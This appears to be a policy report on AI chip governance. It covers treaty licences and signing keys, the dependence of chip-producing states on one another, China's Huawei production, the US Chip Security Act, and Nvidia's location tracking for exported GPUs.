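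A seat on the treaty's council would help importers only while producers respect the council's decisions. A share of the signing keys would give importers stronger protection. If the factory wrote an importers' key into each chip's permanent memory, producers could not later remove it from chips already in use, but they could leave it out of new ones. If total capacity doubled every year and all new chips omitted the key, chips that still required the importers' signature would make up at most half of total capacity after one year and an eighth after three.

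A veto over new rules would also do nothing to ensure that importers' licences are renewed. But if importers could renew their own licences, the treaty would barely bind them. A compromise would be to let them renew only a basic licence, enough for essential services.

An expiry date would protect importers only if it applied to the restrictions on chips rather than to their permission to run. With Aarne and Petrie's three-month updates, the permission expires, so importers would lose their compute if the treaty collapsed. Chips could instead drop the treaty's limits after, say, three years unless a group that included importers had signed an extension. Producers could not remove this expiry date from chips they had already sold. But the chips would need a clock that their owners could not set forward, and the limits would end on schedule even if AI had become more dangerous.

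**Independent appeal.** A tribunal could review a decision to refuse certification or a licence, but its ruling alone would not restart a chip. Importers would be safer if their licences continued during an appeal, and safer still if the tribunal had its own key and could renew them without any producer's consent. A state accused of dangerous training could appeal just to gain time. To guard against this, the tribunal could limit renewals to running existing models. Chips would then have to distinguish reliably between running a model and training one, which Ansari expects to become harder as the two kinds of work grow more alike.

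The stronger versions of these remedies mostly protect chips that an importer already has. A tribunal with a key could keep a data centre running for a few years, but it could not make anyone sell replacements. An importer would need the machines to make its own chips for lasting protection. A producer could hardly take these machines back after delivery, but the draft by Scher and colleagues makes them the hardest items to buy.

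## Which states could make AI chips without the others

Even the states with the largest chip industries rely on foreign machines, parts or skills, so a producer that left an agreement could still depend on the states that stayed in it. How much it depended on them would vary with which steps of production it controlled and how long it could manage without the steps it lacked.

### One chip from design to packaging

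Companies in at least four states help make the B300, one of Nvidia's main AI chips in 2026. Nvidia designs it in the United States. A fab then prints the design onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

TSMC uses these machines to make the chip's logic, the circuits that do the arithmetic. Each B300 has two pieces of logic, both close to the largest size a fab can print, about 850 square millimetres. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them and feed them data fast enough to keep them busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of this memory.

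TSMC then packages the logic and memory together on a base with thousands of very fine wires. TSMC also dominates this step, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or quality. The shares below include the earlier estimates for Nvidia and TSMC.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Home state | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (about 88% of AI GPUs) | United States | Huawei, Cambricon |
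| EUV lithography | ASML (100%) | Netherlands | None |
| Advanced logic | TSMC (more than 90%) | Taiwan | SMIC, with older processes |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron (nearly all) | South Korea, United States | CXMT and XMC, in small volumes |
| Packaging | TSMC (dominant) | Taiwan | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

Counting the suppliers of individual tools brings in more states. Epoch AI's study of Huawei, summarised in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), examined the equipment for stacking chips on top of one another. The American company Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron make machines that etch vertical holes for the wiring. DISCO, also Japanese, makes machines that grind the wafers thin. Austria's EV Group is the only key supplier listed for machines that fuse two whole wafers together.

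### What the number of suppliers shows

According to Belfield, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while 6 to 59 companies make each controlled nuclear good. Often a step has only one company, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield expects this concentration to last, because the industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and high profits have not brought in successful competitors.

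The count is good evidence that an importer would have few other places to buy chips. But it also suggests that producers depend heavily on one another. If a single company controls a production step, its home government can hold up every other producer, including the most powerful one.

The comparison counts companies, but a treaty would bind states, and the three main HBM makers come from only two states. It also applies only to the most advanced chips. If a state would settle for weaker chips, China's CXMT and XMC count as memory makers and SMIC as a logic maker. Belfield judged that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. That may be right for chips that match Nvidia's, but it is too pessimistic for weaker chips that would still be useful.

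### The United States and Taiwan

A state working alone can finish only as many chips as the production step with the least capacity allows. Suppose American plants could make the logic for 20% of Nvidia's output, supply memory for 10% and package 5%. They could complete only 5% of Nvidia's output, even if they made more logic.

These percentages are invented, but packaging has been a real American weakness. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, from TSMC's new fab in Arizona. TSMC still had to send such wafers to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, was then planning to start production at an Arizona plant in 2028. Intel could already make and package advanced chips in the United States, but used that capacity mainly for its own processors. Micron, although American, made most of its memory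 in Asia.

Whether Taiwan kept supplying the United States would matter far more than the exact percentages. The five American companies that held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million in 2026. If all the five companies' chips stopped working, Nvidia could replace them at that rate in about seven months, provided that Taiwan and South Korea kept cooperating and Nvidia sold to nobody else. With 5% of that output, replacement would take 12 years.

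The United States could therefore leave an agreement fairly easily if its allies kept supplying it, but not if they enforced the agreement against it. Taiwan is unlikely to do so because it relies on American defence, but a war or blockade could still cut off the supply.

Taiwan is better able to stop AI chip production than to continue it alone. TSMC makes the logic chips and packages them, but it needs EUV machines from the Netherlands and HBM that comes mostly from South Korean companies. Nvidia, its most important AI customer, owns the designs. Taiwan is also part of the Compute South, despite its fabs.

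### South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands

South Korea may be able to do more of the steps in making AI chips than any other state except China. Besides HBM, Samsung makes advanced logic and packages chips, although on a much smaller scale than TSMC, and several South Korean start-ups design AI chips. South Korea doesn't make EUV machines, but its fabs already have many from ASML. It could probably keep making some AI chips for as long as those machines worked.

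Japan and the Netherlands are in a weaker position because neither makes frontier AI chips in quantity, and the equipment and materials they do make can't be used to train models. Japan is strong in both equipment and materials. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines, and Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond chips together.

Most of these states also have little compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom used to be leading supercomputing countries but now have marginal shares.

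If foreign-held licences stopped the Netherlands' AI chips, it would have to look abroad for replacements, as any importer would. Unlike other importers, though, it could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, spare parts and engineers from a government that shut down AI chips in Dutch hospitals. This threat might protect the Netherlands better than a small chip industry would, but only if the Dutch government were free to carry it out.

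The effect of such a refusal would also depend on the production step. A fab that already has its lithography machines can keep using them after ASML stops selling new ones, though it will eventually need parts and repairs. A packaging plant that stops receiving HBM can finish chips only until its stock runs out. South Korea could therefore reduce output within months by withholding HBM, while a Dutch refusal to sell lithography machines would mostly limit how much output could grow over the following years.

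### China's output

China has companies at nearly every step of chip production, and export controls have given it a strong reason to connect them into a domestic supply chain. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, made about 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's.

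The Council on Foreign Relations describes an even wider gap, arguing that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still not bring it to half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, because a hundredfold increase in Huawei's 2026 output would nearly match what Nvidia might make in 2028.

For an agreement, it matters more how many of Huawei's chips depend on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, despite the export controls. Chinese firms also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, shortly before new American restrictions took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

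Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will include:

- 750,000 with a slower type of memory that CXMT can probably supply
- 430,000 with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM

With these figures, the earlier recovery formula can be applied to a real state. China had the equivalent of about 1.12 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Suppose it lost all of them and could replace them only with Huawei's chips. In the bottom two rows of the table below, each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100.

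| Huawei chips counted | Chips a year | H100-equivalents a year | Time to replace China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2026 output | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 1.3 years |
| Only those with Chinese memory of any kind | 990,000 | About 500,000 | 2.2 years |
| Only those with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | About 120,000 | 9 years |

The time in the middle row is close to the two years that the hypothetical full producer needed, but this is partly because China's stock was so small. If the rest of the world doubled its compute every year, China's restored stock would be only about a fifth of its earlier size relative to everyone else's. The chips in that row would also be a poor substitute for some purposes, because most have the slower memory, which suits them to processing a user's request but makes them less efficient at generating the answer.

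In other ways the table understates China's position. It leaves out other Chinese chip designers, which Epoch AI's assumptions imply make about a fifth of the country's AI compute. It also assumes that every chip would stop working, but a foreign government can switch off a Huawei chip by withholding a licence only if Huawei has first agreed to build the mechanism in. By March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), or about 690,000 H100-equivalents at their rate of 0.76 H100s per chip.

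China is also becoming more able to replace imported chips with its own, though it is not catching up with Nvidia. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly eight times as many as in 2026 but still only 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI roughly estimates 12 to 18 million in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about memory production.

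Ansari adopts an estimate that chips with the mechanisms a treaty needs would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. An agreement that could bind China fairly tightly in 2026 might bind it only loosely by then.

### One data centre and one developer

Satellite images show the effect of China's shortage. Cottier and Bye used them to study Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They judged each building's power capacity from the number and size of its cooling units, and estimated which chips Huawei had available when the building opened. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were running there in November 2026.

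Together these chips have the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range for this estimate is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of it is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Colossus 2 alone has more computing capacity than all the Ascend chips that Huawei will make in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

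China has plenty of electricity, so power is not the main constraint. Huawei also hasn't spread its chips over many equally large sites. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which by August had used about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold.

The experience of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, suggests that Chinese chips can replace foreign ones sooner for some kinds of work than for others. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek also served most of its users on Western hardware at the time.

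Running finished models on Huawei's chips has since become more practical. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. A state that lost its licences would most want to protect this kind of work. Huawei's immature software may delay frontier training on Ascend chips for longer, but a government that left an agreement could keep many services running without such training.

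Chinese developers also use American chips outside China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott referred to reports that they were remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Estimates of China's own stock do not include those chips, and a foreign government could cut off access to them without Beijing's help.

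### The machines that China still buys

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls. It uses an older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors (tiny switches) into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its next chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to change this before the 2030s.

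Huawei plans to get around the limit by stacking layers of logic. It will try this first in phone chips, which are smaller and cooler, and intends to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. The export controls don't cover many of the machines needed for this. Between early and late 2025, China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi rose from about 27% to 45%, which suggests Chinese firms were buying such equipment while they could. They were also trying to replace it with Chinese equipment, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a bonding machine in March 2026.

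The United States Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would restrict the older lithography machines too. It would cover immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind below EUV, and support for machines already in China (EconoTimes, 2026, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*). The limits on support could matter more for a state's independence than the ban on new sales. China owns its DUV machines, but if it cannot maintain them without foreign parts and engineers, its output still depends on foreign consent.

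The MATCH Act would give American allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line. According to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), China provides about 20% of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill could reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face similar pressure in Japan. As of 5 December, supporters were trying to pass the bill as part of the annual defence act before the end of the year.

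The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". His foreign minister said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*). The dispute is real, though Chinese state media had an obvious interest in publicising it. If Washington can decide what ASML sells and repairs, the Netherlands has much less independent power than ASML's monopoly suggests.

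China's commerce ministry also objected in April, warning that the MATCH Act and related bills would seriously undermine the international economic order, as Xinhua reported in *China warns against US export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026). The MATCH Act would slow China's chipmaking if it worked, but it would also give Chinese fabs another reason to replace foreign machines before an agreement could use them.

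### Beijing and the H20

China has already reacted to the possibility that a foreign government could track or disable its chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature (Xinhua, 2025). It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents.

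Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no back doors for remote access or control (Fortune, 2025). The dispute soon spread across Chinese social media (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*). Two weeks later, the Xinhua news agency published a commentary accusing the United States of having the "instincts of a surveillance empire". This followed news that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips (Reuters, 2025, *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking*). The trackers were not part of the chips themselves, but the news must have made Nvidia's denial harder to believe.

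Chinese chips have since taken a larger share of China's market. In June 2026 Deng wrote in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies would probably take much more of the market as Beijing pushed for self-reliance. By October Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, 2026, *Глава Huawei*). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected the Chinese share to keep growing.

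Fear of a shut-off function may not have caused the change. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory in 2024, well before the regulator summoned Nvidia, and American controls had already made Nvidia's best chips hard to buy. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress* attributes Huawei's strategy to those controls, Huawei's limited access to advanced manufacturing, and growing pressure on Chinese buyers to choose local products. The suspicions about the H20 probably increased that pressure, but it is hard to say by how much.

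They are unlikely to have raised Huawei's output in 2026, because Huawei could already sell more chips than it could make. In September it shelved a plan to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A shortage of memory limited production, and greater suspicion of Nvidia among customers would not ease that shortage right away. It could still bring more investment in Chinese memory plants, which would raise output only some years later.

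Many Chinese buyers evidently still wanted Nvidia's chips. According to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found Chinese projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) linked to restricted Nvidia processors. The total includes planned purchases as well as finished installations. Some buyers, then, cared more about better performance than about the legal risk and the suspected back door.

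Letting China legally buy more American chips might slow its switch to domestic ones, but it would also make China's leaders more dependent on a supplier they distrust. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200 chips, a later version of the H100, would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. If those chips needed an American licence to run, China would have far more compute to lose. After the H20 affair, it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting them on those terms unless it also held a key.

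### A matter of degree

No state can make a chip like the B300 without the others. China can make weaker chips in useful numbers, and South Korea might be able to make a smaller number. The United States has by far the most compute and the best designs, but without Taiwan it could fall behind China in the number of AI chips it finishes at home. States also differ in how long they could keep producing chips alone.

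Small groups of states could be much more independent than any single state. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could keep making Nvidia's chips for years with the machines they already have. They would need help from the Netherlands and Japan to expand production or eventually to replace those machines. Together, the five would lose little by leaving an agreement that China had joined. A treaty that deliberately divided the supply chain would have to separate these allies, who now have strong reasons to cooperate.

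Being a chip producer is therefore a matter of degree, and a state's position can change. This makes an agreement that divides states into two classes harder to write for AI chips than for nuclear weapons. No single event like a nuclear test marks a state as a chip producer, because a state becomes less dependent on others one machine or memory plant at a time.

Negotiators could define a producer state by how many AI chips it can finish each year without foreign parts, but they would have to measure this regularly and decide how good a chip must be to count. China's Ascend 950s would not count if a chip had to match an H100. If any chip that can run a useful model counted, China might qualify as a producer before the United States did, even though Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's.

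## American chip tracking and whom it covers

A set of American export rules is the closest thing today to a hardware-based AI commitment. The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of AI chips sold abroad, and Nvidia has begun to demand such checks from some foreign customers. Neither is a treaty, and the United States can change or drop its export rules on its own. An importer's main choice is whether to buy the chips on those terms.

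### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says the aim is to keep exported chips from the Chinese military.

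The committee's version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for certain advanced AI chips. The requirement covers any such chip that a company exports, ships from one foreign country to another, or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a slightly different version from June, defines that term as any country under an American arms embargo, including China, or any other country the department names.

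Despite its name, a chip security mechanism need not be in the chip. The June version permits:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular signed statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company or another body the department considers reliable
- location checks by timed signals, using software or firmware
- other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

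The Commerce Department chooses among these, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that one is enough. An auditor with a list of serial numbers could therefore satisfy the Act. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them.

The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a similar case, in which American prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. Timed signals would be harder to fake this way, because a dummy server does not hold the real chip's secret key.

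The department would have few people to do the checking. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the department would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Those employees would also have to write the regulations, process licence applications and look for unlicensed exporters, so most of the routine checking would fall to chip companies and their customers.

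### Later deadlines and weaker duties

The Act's deadlines have become longer since 2025. The table follows Rehman's comparison.

| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require basic mechanisms for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Set up reporting of diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assess better mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
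| Require the better mechanisms | Mandatory, within two years of the assessment | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused the delays. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, basic checks would be due by the end of 2027, but better ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Ansari's earliest expected date for wide use of chips with a treaty's mechanisms is only about a year later.

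The June version is weaker still. The March version requires the department to mandate mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version requires this only as far as the department's own recommendations to Congress support it. The March version also obliges the department to make companies report chips that fail a check, whereas under the June version the department's rule "may include" such a duty. If the rule omits this duty, a company could discover that chips were missing without having to report it under the Act.

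### Remote disabling

The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, says that nothing in the Act directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning. Its examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The June 2026 version keeps this clause and adds that the Act does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks.

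The clause limits what Congress is ordering the department to do, but it does not forbid remote disabling. The June version leaves the department's other export-control powers intact, so the department could try to use them to require an off-switch, though chip companies would probably challenge that requirement in court.

Earlier wording came closer to restricting chips. The July 2025 draft includes a passage, apparently marked for deletion, that would have required the department to study ways to verify workloads and to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips. The June 2026 version mentions neither, although the department could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use.

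Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he was planning a bill to track exported chips and prevent them from booting if they were not properly licensed. He now cosponsors the Chip Security Act and intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

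If the chips themselves enforced those licences, Foster's bill would create something like the operating licence in the treaty proposals, but under one country's law. Importers could lose compute after a dispute with Washington even if they had never joined an agreement. It would matter a great deal whether the bill also covered chips inside the United States.

### The defence bill

Supporters are trying to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga tried this in 2025 (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*) and offered his June 2026 version of the Act as an amendment to the 2027 bill. The House passed that bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

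The same month, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. In November, senators were considering three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, for their version of the bill.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he backed the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But the Act was not yet law, and negotiators could still change the deadlines, the permitted mechanisms or the clause on kill switches.

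### Whether tracking is feasible

The chip industry and the Act's supporters disagree about whether the tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said to him that the company could do what the Act required. He summarised their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

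Foster admitted that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. As a cosponsor, he has an interest in making the Act look practical. Still, Reuters had already found independent experts who agreed with him that the technology was readily available and that much of it was built into Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's own products also support Foster. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring data-centre chips that can also indicate which country they are in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the location check as optional software that relies on security features already in the GPUs. The industry association wrote its letter about three months after the announcement.

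On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that "neoclouds" (specialised companies that buy GPUs and rent out the computing power) based outside the United States will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security will be able to use the results in its audits. Nvidia will continue to check some customers' sites after delivery.

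*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but 100,000 is less than 2% of the chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Existing users were also mostly monitoring their own machines, whereas a smuggler would try to defeat the software, so its record so far is little evidence of how well it would resist tampering.

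The two sides may also have different requirements in mind. The Act would accept audits or signed statements, neither of which needs new technology. The association's doubts are a stronger objection to a rule requiring every exported chip to verify its own location.

Nvidia can impose its own conditions because customers want more chips than it can supply. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report in *The Information* that neoclouds must now disclose their customers and each customer's needs before Nvidia allocates them chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment. An importer's access to compute could therefore depend on a private seller's conditions as well as American law.

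### Megaspeed and remote access

Nvidia tightened its checks during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American authorities are investigating for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China. In November, news outlets reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly believe to be a Chinese spy. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November and said an independent investigation would continue.

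Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Fortune, and that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system, which weighs nearly two tons, would not fit in a backpack. The senators were much more concerned, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk for profit, as Hendrix reports.

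Scott complained of both smuggling and remote access, but location checks would help only with smuggling. A check can reveal that a chip has been moved from Singapore to China, but not that a Chinese company is renting it over the internet, because the chip stays in Singapore.

The Commerce Department had announced a rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Data centres outside the United States now need an American licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, according to Faisal.

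American export rules usually calculate these points by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip frontier cluster. Small Chinese customers could still rent chips freely, but a company training a large model could not.

Martin reports that the rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Nvidia said it would comply and urged Congress to give the rule a basis in statute.

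The remote-access rule reaches further than the Chip Security Act in one respect. A Malaysian company may need US permission to serve a Chinese customer from a data centre in Malaysia, even if its chips never move. The United States can demand this because the data centre depends on American chips. Malaysia has no similar power over whom an American data centre serves.

### Finding a chip and stopping it

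Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia owns 10,000 AI chips and secretly sells 1,000 of them to a buyer in China. At the next location check, those chips reply too slowly or not at all. A broken network or a faulty machine could also cause a missing reply, so the June version of the Act requires the department to allow a reasonable time for verification and repair. After that, the department may learn of the problem and may investigate the neocloud, fine it or block further exports to it.

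The 1,000 chips keep running in China throughout. If they had needed operating licences, the issuer could have stopped them without finding them or punishing the seller.

Tracking therefore works best against companies that want to buy more chips or have assets that American courts can reach. It would do little to deter a shell company set up for a single shipment, but it would still help investigators trace smuggling routes. Several failed checks from one region could lead them to other sellers.

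Leaving a tracking agreement would also hurt a state much less than leaving one based on operating licences. If a state threw out the auditors and blocked the location checks, all its chips would still run, so f in the recovery formula would be 0. Its suppliers could refuse to sell it more chips, but Belfield's import ban carries the same penalty.

### Same chip, different duties

The rules depend on where a chip is and who runs it.

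| Chip | Chip Security Act, June 2026 version | Nvidia's new requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip in the United States | No duty | Not covered |
| Nvidia chip abroad, run by an American cloud company | The company's own signed statements may be enough | Not covered |
| Nvidia chip abroad, run by a foreign neocloud | Any permitted mechanism the department chooses | Fleet Intelligence |
| Huawei chip in China | No duty | Not covered |

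The June 2026 version says explicitly that the Act does not direct the department to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. American companies also have an advantage abroad, where they can vouch for their own chips if they keep continuous, secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The July 2025 draft offered this option only to American companies and their subsidiaries. The June version would let the department extend it to other organisations it considers reliable, but a foreign company would need its approval first.

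The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, based on its view of the risk and of American foreign policy. It might accept signed statements from one importer and demand location checks from another, and neither would have a vote on the decision.

Companies that only manufacture chips would have no duties under the Act, so nobody would inspect TSMC's fabs under this law.

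Rehman argues that the Commerce Department should be required to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, partly because the record could help verify a later treaty. The Act makes this record optional. Even a complete record would leave out the compute in the United States, which is most of the world's total. Verifiers who started from such a record would know much more about data centres in Malaysia than about those in Texas.

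The June version of the Act would also let the department waive any requirement that placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, if the waiver met a national-security test. The department would have to show that its other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips not covered by the rules, and give Congress 30 days' notice. Importers might therefore get lighter checks if Huawei began to sell enough chips abroad. Huawei's worldwide sales plan is on hold, so importers have little to bargain with for now.

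### Whether trusted importers would get more chips

Supporters argue that tracking would also benefit importers. The United States may block a sale to an honest buyer because it cannot tell whether the chips will stay with that buyer. If it could check, it might approve more sales. The July 2025 draft says that chip security mechanisms could allow more partners to receive "streamlined and larger shipments". It also suggests faster licensing for chips with the better mechanisms.

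International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval. But Richard Rudometkin, its vice president of global sales, said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced new compliance requirements. He worried that the remote-access rule could end up "vilifying an entire region".

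The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to increase the number of export licences that the department denies. It does not forecast approvals, which could also rise if more buyers applied, so its estimate does not disprove the supporters' case. Suppose the department now approves 80 of 100 applications. If better tracking attracted 200 applications and the department approved 170, denials would rise from 20 to 30, but approvals would more than double.

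The law offers importers very little certainty, since even one that installed every tracking tool and passed every audit would have no right to buy more chips. The June 2026 version drops the passage about larger shipments and asks the department only to report any recommendations for more flexible export controls.

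## How tightly the Gulf states, India and Southeast Asia are held

In July 2026 the United States allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and two Emirati companies to buy its best AI chips without a licence. In November it began to require licences for AI chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. A simple division between producers and importers would treat all five states alike as importers, although they want very different numbers of chips and some have much more than others to offer Washington.

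### What Huawei can sell abroad

An importer that lost its American chips would probably turn first to Huawei, which so far has had little to sell. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips, and Emirati buyers showed little interest, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*. The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* reports that Huawei could not make enough of the better 910C to offer it to these buyers, and that it closed no deals.

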